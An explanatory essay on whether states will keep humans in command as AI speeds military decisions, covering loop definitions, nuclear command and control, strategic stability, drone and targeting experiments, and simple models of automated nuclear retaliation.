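# Human control over military command and the strategic stability of automated warfare

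## Military command, human control and strategic stability

Human command means that people, not machines, decide whether, when and against whom a state uses force, and can stop it. Armed forces gave parts of that work to machines long ago. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters on its own in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In autumn 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed something more ambitious, an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

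If machines came to make military decisions faster or better than people do, it is unclear whether states would keep humans in command, and whether their choice would make war more or less likely. A state that waits for human approval may lose to an opponent that does not. But removing humans from command may alarm a rival into attacking early, or it may deter that rival more firmly than any human could.

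Many objections to machine command rest on the unreliability of AI, which can misread a sensor or fail in conditions its builders never tested. Other objections would hold even if machines had better judgement than humans. For example, a ruler may want to keep the power to start a war in his own hands. This difference matters for forecasts, because a state whose only objection is unreliability has no reason to keep humans in command once its machines are reliable.

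### The levels of decision

Military command involves several kinds of decision, and a state may automate one while leaving another to people. A government decides whether to go to war. Commanders and their staffs draw up campaign plans, which set the objectives, their order and the forces assigned to each. Officers choose targets. The final decision, the engagement, is whether a particular weapon fires at a particular object at a given moment. A nuclear launch takes the form of an engagement but has the consequences of a decision to go to war, so it needs to be treated separately.

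In 2026, US policymakers took different approaches to human control at different levels of decision. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opened the way to more AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg's account of internal documents, relayed in *Le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software for the same level. For individual engagements, a bipartisan bill from three members of Congress would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defence (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). For nuclear launch, the administration promised in May to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", according to the Arms Control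 Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

The missile-defence exemption is easy to understand because an incoming missile leaves little time for approval, and destroying it will seldom kill anyone. But the levels overlap. In June 1958 President Eisenhower discussed giving commanders advance authority to fire nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles, which would have exploded mainly over American and Canadian territory. Eisenhower treated this as a political question, even though it formally concerned single, defensive engagements. He recalled the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's view that war was a political act and concluded that "we must expect the civil authorities to seek control", according to the meeting notes quoted in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017).

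### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe human control in relation to a "loop", the continuous cycle in which a system finds, selects and attacks targets. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can interrupt the system. A human out of the loop takes no part once the system is switched on.

Much of the debate relies on official wording from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (November 2012). The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A human-supervised autonomous weapon gives its operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has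 selected. Later readers matched these categories to the "loop" terms, a word the directive does not use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) equates autonomous weapons with "out of the loop", supervised ones with "on the loop" and semi-autonomous ones with "in the loop".

The department's categories match the "loop" terms only loosely. It also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, so a person may be monitoring a weapon with that label. A semi-autonomous weapon may need less approval than "in the loop" suggests, because the operator can select a group of targets and leave the choice of individual targets to the weapon. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The definition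 does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, it kept the definition of an autonomous weapon but dropped "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The 2012 glossary had already defined an operator as a person, so the deletion may mean little. US policy is more often misread as requiring a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls this requirement a myth, and the Congressional Research Service confirms in the 2026 update of its primer that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

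The department's 2012 directive set a vaguer standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. Lethal systems with more autonomy needed the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development and again before fielding. The White House has since ordered a review of the directive, with a 90-day limit.

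A weapon's place in this scheme can also depend on how a force chooses to use it. The Altius drone, made by the US defence company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril markets it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security argues that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the decision to let it act alone. If only procedure keeps a human in the loop, a force can drop that requirement during a war.

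### From the sensor to the launch order

Nuclear command and control comprises the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, support the launch decision and carry out the order. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment publication compares the American version to a nervous system, without which the missiles, submarines and bombers could be paralysed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists its five functions in US doctrine. Managing the forces (training, deployment, maintenance) and planning for their use go on all the time, while the other three follow one another in a crisis.

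The first function is situation monitoring, in which sensors on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space collect signs of an attack, and staff assess them and pass them upward. In the second, decision-making, the leader hears the assessment, consults advisers and chooses a response. In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order a launch. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes a Russian procedure that involves the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff together. The last function, force direction, turns the choice into orders that crews carry out, and also covers orders to stop. Under launch on warning, a policy of firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands, the whole sequence may have to be completed within minutes. In other scenarios, leaders would have days or weeks.

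A state could put a machine at any of these points, so promising a "human in the loop" means little unless the state specifies which points a human will control. In 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American promise of May 2026 also covers informing the president and executing the decision. Many systems still fall outside it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into the nuclear systems or the formal decision, but he thought it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems.

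### First strikes and strategic stability

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack launched before the other side has used its nuclear weapons, usually to destroy them. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If both sides have it, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, explains that early nuclear strategists found this reassuring because starting a nuclear war never makes sense when the victim can always devastate the attacker in return.

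What worried those strategists was a war that neither side wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that in a severe crisis the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could itself push two states over the brink, as Acton (2013) recounts in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. A little arithmetic shows how. Let *W* be the loss a state expects if it waits and the enemy strikes first, and *F* the loss if it strikes first and suffers whatever retaliation survives. Let *p* be the probability, in its leader's mind, that the enemy is about to attack. If peace costs nothing, waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *W*, and striking costs *F*. Striking first therefore looks better when

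*p* > *F* / *W*.

Under mutual assured destruction, the loss from striking first (*F*) is about as large as the loss from waiting and being attacked (*W*), so even a leader who is nearly certain of an attack gains nothing by going first. If a first strike could halve the loss, a leader who thought an attack slightly more likely than not would be tempted to strike. The rival makes the same calculation, and each leader's estimate of the probability of attack (*p*) rises with the fear he attributes to the other.

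Automation can affect both sides of this inequality. AI that tracked mobile missile launchers and submarines would lower *F* for the state that owned it, a prospect Shanahan considers especially destabilising. Changing how a state gathers and reads warnings would raise or lower *p*. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) expect AI to weaken stability if a dominant power uses it to compromise a weaker rival's deterrent, and to strengthen stability if the weaker power uses it to catch up.

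Calculations like these are a poor guide to what a frightened government would do because, as Acton notes, they leave out emotion, bad advice and miscommunication. He also thinks a state that feared an attack would be more likely to fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike.

"Strategic stability" is the condition in which such pressures are absent, but strategists have never agreed on how much it should cover. In the narrow sense, it means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or to build more of them. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* gives the same two conditions. In the broad sense, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. Some governments extend the term to peaceful relations in general, which makes it too broad to explain much. Acton prefers a definition even narrower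 than the first, which counts only incentives that come from fear of the other side's first use. His critics object that wars have political causes. He agrees but replies that when relations break down, for whatever reason, it is still better that nobody feels pressed to fire first.

The choice of definition matters because a change that increases stability in one sense may reduce it in the other. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model in which a state's incentive to strike first depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each expects of the other. In this model, nuclear instability sharply reduces the probability of conventional war. The intuition is that rational governments avoid a border war when it might set off a nuclear first strike. The defence analyst Elbridge Colby raised a similar concern about policy at a Carnegie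 Endowment (2013) event, arguing that a narrow focus on reducing the risk of nuclear use can undermine the deterrence of major conventional war.

The reverse effect, in which stability at the nuclear level leaves room for fighting below it, is known as the stability-instability paradox. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) offers the war in Ukraine as a possible case, since Russia has fought there and the West has armed Ukraine without either side using nuclear weapons. One war cannot establish the pattern, and Trager's result holds for the rational players in his model. Even so, a finding about human command and nuclear first strikes cannot be assumed to hold for war in general, because if keeping humans in command makes nuclear relations more stable, conventional war could become more likely.

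### The always/never dilemma

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to launch always when its leaders order it and never otherwise. Measures that help meet one demand tend to make the other harder to meet, and scholars of nuclear command call this the always/never dilemma. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand, which makes it a trilemma.

Pre-delegation is the practice of authorising subordinate commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's instructions of 1957 allowed US forces to use them in certain circumstances when there was no time for the president to decide. This protected against decapitation, an attack that kills a state's leaders or cuts them off from their forces before they can order retaliation, but it also meant that a general could start a nuclear war by mistake or on his own initiative. Tight central control reduces that risk, but it is slower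 and leaves the decision to a small group whom an enemy could kill. Arceneaux observes that all states must hand over the ability to fire at some point, because soldiers deliver the weapons. In his account, timing matters most, and states that hand over this ability late in a crisis do the most for stability but run the greatest risk of being unable to retaliate.

Automation makes this trade-off more severe. A state could install a computer that launches its missiles if sensors report nuclear explosions on its territory and its leaders stop responding. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was similar but only partly automated. Retaliation would then follow even if everyone entitled to order it were dead, which serves the goal of "always". But a sensor fault during a communications failure would cause the same launch in peacetime. A human officer might doubt the sensor report, as one did during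 the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

The "never" requirement rules out both accidents and launches without proper authority. A computer that could not mistake a fault for an attack would prevent only the accidents. It would still act on instructions that leaders wrote beforehand for a war they could barely imagine, a difficulty Feaver and Geers raise about pre-delegation to people. They also point out that a commander with pre-delegated authority necessarily has the ability to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command. A machine with the power to launch alone would give the same ability to whoever controlled its instructions, however accurate its sensors were.

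## What human decisions cost in conventional war

Keeping people in command has drawbacks for an armed force even when they decide well. People need time to decide, and the force needs enough of them with the right training. If the weapon is far away, they also need a radio link to it, which an enemy can jam. These drawbacks affect different levels of decision, so human control may be ruinous in one task and have almost no drawbacks in another.

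### Time to decide

In 2025 the US Air Force compared human and machine planning in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The experiments tested planning at the level between a whole campaign and a single shot. Planners were given a set of targets, aircraft and weapons, and had to work out which aircraft should attack which targets, by what route and with what support. Military staffs call such a plan a course of action.

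In the second experiment, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was about 400 times faster per plan. Some of its plans would not have worked, usually for subtle reasons such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. But the companies had spent only two weeks building their tools, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rates the software as about as accurate as the humans. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

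In the third experiment, software tools from six companies and an Air Force team worked on the same problems as American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley gives the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, while the humans typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the humans' plans.

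The gap in quality probably overstates the machines' advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately pushed people beyond their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but their problems included a strange electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship. They had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing and then plan under pressure, without their usual networks. The company with the best tool had reworked all the briefing data into a form its software could process. The gap in speed is better evidence because it appeared in all three experiments, and the machines were seven times faster in the first.

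Greatly speeding up one step of planning may shorten the whole process only slightly. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If each step took people 19 minutes, the whole process would last about four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save only 7 percent of that time.

Suppose, however, that software took over the other steps too. It would write ten plans in eight seconds, and an officer who spent one minute checking each plan would need ten minutes, or about 99 percent of the total time. Human review adds little to the delay when staff work is slow, but its share grows as more of that work is automated, and so does the temptation to drop it.

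### The radio link

Dependence on a radio link matters most in individual engagements. In Ukraine, both armies rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. Jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot often loses contact just before impact. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

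With machine guidance, the pilot finds a target, confirms it and flips a switch, and software on the drone then tracks the target and steers for the last part of the flight. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that this raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a unit needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit. That is about eight drones at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent, which fits the study's finding that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

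These rates come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, not controlled trials, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in the results. Other accounts start from a higher baseline. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts the effectiveness of FPV drones at 20 to 50 percent and warns that the data are fragmentary. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who said that manual hit rates had fallen to 30 to 50 percent. An improvement from 50 to 70 percent is useful, but far smaller than the eightfold gain between the extremes of the CSIS figures. There is little doubt, though, that AI guidance raises hit rates. Trench Art, which covers the drone war, credits it with largely solving the jamming problem that had threatened Ukraine's drone campaign.

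The software in these drones took over the steering after a person had chosen the target. The improvement therefore came from replacing human piloting, and a force can have nearly all of it while keeping a human in the loop. The force does lose the chance to call the drone off during the final approach, much as a gunner cannot recall a shell.

Jamming threatens human command when it cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, because the drone must then choose one alone or abandon the mission. The Ukrainian company ZIR System is working towards drones that could search a specified zone and attack what they find there without any communication. As of July 2026, every drone still needed at least one human operator, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026). *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by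 October, President Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

A force can also protect the link between pilot and drone. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* describes drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Russia's first appeared in March 2024, and by January 2026 both sides typically flew them 15 to 25 kilometres. The pilot stays in control because jammers can't break the connection, but the heavy spool means the drone can carry less explosive, and the fibre catches on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

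### Trained people

Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, by Molloy's count. Flying one by hand takes long practice, but according to CSIS, a soldier can learn to fly one with machine guidance in 30 minutes to a day. Machine guidance relieves the shortage of skilled pilots, but it does not reduce the number of operators needed as long as each drone requires one.

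Using fewer people would require each operator to direct many drones, and approving each attack would soon become impossible. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that armies are organised into squads, companies and battalions largely because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers directly. A swarm of cooperating drones would not have this limit. When CSIS conducted its interviews, Ukraine had tried swarms only in small experiments.

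An army can take soldiers away from the front without taking them out of command. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated all the machines remotely. A country short of soldiers can save lives this way, although it still needs operators. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect shrinking working-age populations to push Russia and China further, towards systems that fight without human intervention.

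Staff numbers also limit how many targets a force can find and assess. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite operator, said in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day's images from its satellites. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. To address this, the Pentagon uses the Maven Smart System, software that marks possible targets in images, combines them with other intelligence and proposes weapons to strike them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff.

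An exercise is easier than a war, and two decades of ordinary progress in computing must explain part of the difference. Those 2,000 people may also have spent most of their time gathering information. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is roughly right, a force can automate most of the labour of targeting and still leave the choice of targets to officers.

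### The argument that human control means defeat

Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, argued bluntly against human control in December 2023: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* records his reasoning that time is critical on the battlefield and that machines will act faster and more accurately than people. Kendall said humans could watch what the AI was doing, but would also lose if they tried to intervene. If so, keeping a human on the loop as a supervisor would not provide real control either.

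Kendall made a different argument in July 2026, after leaving office. He said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", so long as one can be confident of that. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that he drew on a flight in an F-16 whose AI pilot had performed as well as the experienced human in the opposing aircraft. On this argument, a human check can make decisions worse as well as slower, because the human may overrule a better judgement with a worse one. This argument applies only once the AI really is better, whereas the argument from speed could apply sooner.

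Scharre recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. Such machines could still win if their speed made up for their errors, as in a simple duel won by the side that makes the first good decision. Suppose a human-controlled side makes one decision every ten seconds and gets 90 percent right, while a machine-controlled side makes one every second and gets 45 percent right. In ten seconds the humans can expect 0.9 good decisions and the machines 4.5, so if the timing is random, the machines win about five duels in six.

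The result depends on mistakes wasting time but doing no other harm. In the same ten seconds, the machines also make 5.5 bad decisions, compared with 0.1 for the humans. That hardly matters if a bad decision is a missed shot, but if it brings down a friendly aircraft, the faster side may do itself more harm than the enemy does. US Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. Work's scenario is therefore most threatening where a force can repeat its decisions quickly and survive its errors, and much less threatening where it decides only once and cannot reverse the outcome.

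Hill and Gerras extend Kendall's claim to whole wars. They predict that complex, fast-moving operations will overwhelm human decision-makers, who will resort to risky shortcuts. Kendall's flight and most of the measurements concern only engagements or single steps in planning. Hill and Gerras themselves want rigorous tests of machines against the best human experts in complex simulated battles.

### Where speed is decisive

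Missile defence is the clearest case for Kendall's argument about speed, which states accepted for this task decades before modern AI. The Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system have long had fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for humans to handle (Breaking Defense, 2024). Scharre dates such systems to the 1980s at the latest, but notes that forces have seldom used the automated modes in combat.

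In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from Maven. CSIS's account of Maven calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The two comparisons are hard to reconcile, because if the United States managed about half as much in 2003, before Maven existed, the software can hardly have multiplied the number of strikes by ten. The available aircraft and munitions had also changed, so neither comparison isolates what Maven contributed.

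The pace then fell, settling at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The software had not slowed down, but aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and commanders were probably saving their long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each.

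US forces were also limited to the targets they knew about. On the first day, they worked from a list that Central Command had built up long before the war. Once they had exhausted it, staff had to identify and confirm new targets and plan the attacks. This human work does take time, and Maven exists to reduce that time.

None of this required the United States to remove people from the decision. Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI cut processes that had taken hours or even days to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. At 1,000 targets a day, one officer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each target, while twenty working in parallel would have almost half an hour. Adding officers allows more time for each targeting decision, but it cannot do so when a missile is seconds away. These figures don't show whether the US checks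 were thorough, and critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

On the ground in Ukraine, decisions are even less of a constraint. Meduza reports that an advance of a hundred metres requires days or weeks of preparation and often the right weather. Long-range drone strikes also require preparation. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages before a mission, and routes for such drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. A machine that made the final decision in a millisecond would reduce very little of the preparation time.

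Political decisions also move at their own pace, however fast the strikes. The United States and Israel had struck more than 15,000 targets in Iran by the fourteenth day of the war, but as it entered its fourth week, CSIS saw few signs that Iranian officials wanted a ceasefire.

### Twenty seconds and two days

Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds. The ship's computer needs two seconds to confirm the track and the interceptor needs 12 to reach the missile, which leaves six seconds. If an officer takes five seconds to approve the shot, the approval uses a quarter of the total time and the defence still works, with one second to spare. If two missiles arrive together and the same officer approves the shots one after the other, the second interceptor arrives four seconds too late. The share of time that approval takes understates the problem, because the delay does no harm until the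 spare time runs out, and then the ship is lost.

A commander who has two days to decide whether to open a new phase of a campaign can spend two hours questioning the plan and use only about 4 percent of that time. The check may not delay the operation at all. If fuel and ammunition need 30 hours to arrive, she can question the plan while the trucks are on the road. An error would also do far more harm than a wasted interceptor, so the check is more valuable here.

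The ship's captain can also keep some control by deciding earlier. The automated modes start only when people activate them, so a captain can switch one on when an attack seems likely and off again afterwards. Humans then have no part in individual shots, but they still decide when the machine may shoot. This works well for a ship on the open sea, where almost anything approaching at missile speed is a threat, but badly for a drone over a town, because nobody can say in advance who will be there.

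### Why the cost is smaller for nuclear use

The pressure to automate conventional war comes largely from repetition. In Iran, US forces searched for hidden missiles and drones, attacked them, checked the result and often began again. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a military analysis that called this a "90-second war" stretched over months. A 30-second delay for each of 10,000 targets adds up to more than 83 hours of human attention. By contrast, a government would decide to use nuclear weapons once, or at most a few times.

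Nuclear weapons also require less of the judgement that machines speed up. AI Frontiers points out that their targets are large and that planners have usually chosen them in advance. Cities and airbases also stay in place while a president decides. Ballistic missiles need no pilot, so they have no video link for an enemy to jam during the final approach, although the launch order still has to reach the crews. And because there is no stream of new targets to sift, automation offers almost none of the staff savings that make Maven attractive.

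Military procurement requests are consistent with this. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Published requests would not reveal a secret programme, but they do indicate where the army wants help.

Two nuclear tasks, hunting an enemy's mobile missile launchers and launching on warning, resemble conventional war more closely. The launchers move and hide, so an attacker has to find them repeatedly. For launch on warning, AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and expects manoeuvring hypersonic weapons to cut it to under ten. A leader who deliberates for six minutes uses a fifth of a 30-minute window but three-quarters of an eight-minute one. A leader who can count on a second-strike capability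 does not have to meet that deadline.

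## Secure retaliation as a reason to keep humans in command

A state with a second-strike capability can wait out a nuclear alarm. Some strategists extend this reasoning to rivalry between states as a whole, arguing that a nuclear power that can always retaliate may be able to keep people in command even when its rivals hand decisions to faster machines.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the claim that a rival cannot conquer a state that is sure of retaliating, however fast the rival's forces decide, because the state would destroy the rival's cities in response. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment defended this claim in an 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in November 2025, alongside Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security. In his view, contests between nuclear-armed states depend less on which side has more weapons or money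 than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters the Russian government considers vital.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work). They conclude that the first country to build it will not "rule the world" so long as its rivals can still retaliate.

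If a nuclear state's ability to retaliate is secure, slow human command may cause it to lose battles, money or influence, but does not threaten its survival. The state can therefore accept these risks and keep people in command.

Secure retaliation also affects how a state sets up its warning system. Such a system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack, and adjusting it to avoid one error makes the other more likely. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that a missed attack does less harm to a state that can still retaliate. Such a state can concentrate on avoiding false alarms and let its officers doubt the sensors, while a state that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first strike cannot risk missing an attack.

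If an attack kills a country's leaders, its surviving weapons are of little use unless the order to retaliate already exists. Britain prepares for this without automation by having each of its missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The submarine's commander opens it only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

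This shows only that a secure state can safely keep humans in command. The state also needs a reason to do so, such as the danger of machine error or the wishes of its leaders.

### A prediction about confident states

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, expects that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways, other things being equal (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026). In the 2019 version, Horowitz and colleagues wrote that an insecure state might automate early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines, or adopt a more automated launch posture. These steps offer speed and endurance but raise the risk of accidents, and a state that already trusts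 its deterrent gains little from them.

Nobody has yet tested this prediction. Horowitz calls it "an empirical question" and says the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent to provide evidence. A few facts fit the prediction. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016 the general in charge of the US bomber force said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, by contrast, has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers.

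Russia does not fit the theory easily, because its large and varied arsenal should give it confidence. Horowitz attributes its behaviour to its weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it adds a second cause, and he adds a third when he suggests that autocrats may automate because they distrust their soldiers. With three possible causes and only nine nuclear-armed states, almost any pattern of behaviour would fit the theory. A proper test would need evidence of how secure each government felt before it decided what to automate.

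The prediction also assumes that governments that feel secure will act cautiously. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, criticises the similar assumption that the threat of mutual destruction makes states careful. She argues that AI disrupts this logic by making nuclear decisions faster, more opaque and subject to algorithmic bias.

### A simple model of automated retaliation

An automated retaliation system, once activated, can launch nuclear weapons or pass on launch authority without a new decision by the leadership. It may deter a disarming attack, but it can also launch by mistake.

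Let *a* be the yearly chance of a disarming attack when retaliation depends on people, and *b* the chance once it is automatic. Let *e* be the rise in the yearly chance of a false launch. Automation lowers the total yearly risk only if

*a* − *b* > *e*.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose that automation raises the annual chance of a false launch by 1 in 20,000.

A secure state faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disarming attack each year. Automation cannot make the state safer overall, because even if it removed that danger completely, it would introduce a risk of 5 in 100,000.

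A vulnerable state might face a 200 in 100,000 chance of attack each year. If automation halves that chance but raises the yearly chance of a false launch by 5 in 100,000, the total risk falls from 200 to 105 in 100,000. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would fall from about 9.5 percent to about 5 percent.

If automation halves the chance of attack, it breaks even for a state whose yearly chance of being attacked would otherwise be 1 in 10,000. A state that thinks its risk is higher has a reason to automate.

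The result for the secure state depends on how often the machine makes mistakes. Suppose better technology cut the added risk of a false launch to 1 in a million per year. Halving a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of attack would lower the risk by 5 in a million, so automation would reduce even the secure state's total risk by 4 in a million each year. Almost any other reason for keeping people in charge could outweigh so small a gain. Still, a strong second strike does not by itself rule out automation once machines are reliable.

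The model counts a false launch and a disarming attack as equally bad, but a government may not. A false launch would start an unwanted nuclear war against a rival with its whole arsenal intact, while a disarming attack would leave the country defenceless. The vulnerable state would have to consider a false launch more than 20 times as bad as a disarming attack before automation stopped being worthwhile.

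The model also leaves out the rival's reaction. A rival that learned of the system might build its own, whose false launches would add to the danger. It might also fear an accident so much that it became more likely to attack in a crisis, in which case *b* could be larger than *a*. Keeping the system secret would prevent these reactions, but a secret system would deter no one. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, its purpose was to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning. If it did that, it may have prevented some mistaken launches by humans, and a realistic value of *e* would have to include that benefit.

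The most serious problem is that nobody knows how likely a disarming attack is. If the chance had been 1 in 500 every year for the past 80 years, there would still have been an 85 percent chance of seeing no attack. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing none would have been 99.9 percent. Eighty years without an attack are therefore weak evidence of which of these risks a government faces, and it has to rely on its own sense of danger.

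### Why leaders would keep the launch decision

A state whose ability to retaliate is secure has little to gain from automating it, so its leaders' preferences will probably decide whether it does. Among other things, leaders want freedom to bargain. Horowitz argues that they avoid limiting their own choices over escalation because they want to control any nuclear use. In a crisis, a president may want to wait, fire one weapon instead of hundreds, or accept terms he would have refused the day before. Instructions written in advance could take these choices away.

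Better machine judgement would weaken this objection but not remove it. If a machine bargained better than the president, it could keep the same choices open and use them more skilfully. It would still need information about how much the country would give up for peace, which leaders often work out only when they have to. Some leaders may also want to limit their own choices, since Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found some evidence in *Out of the Loop* that automation makes nuclear threats more believable.

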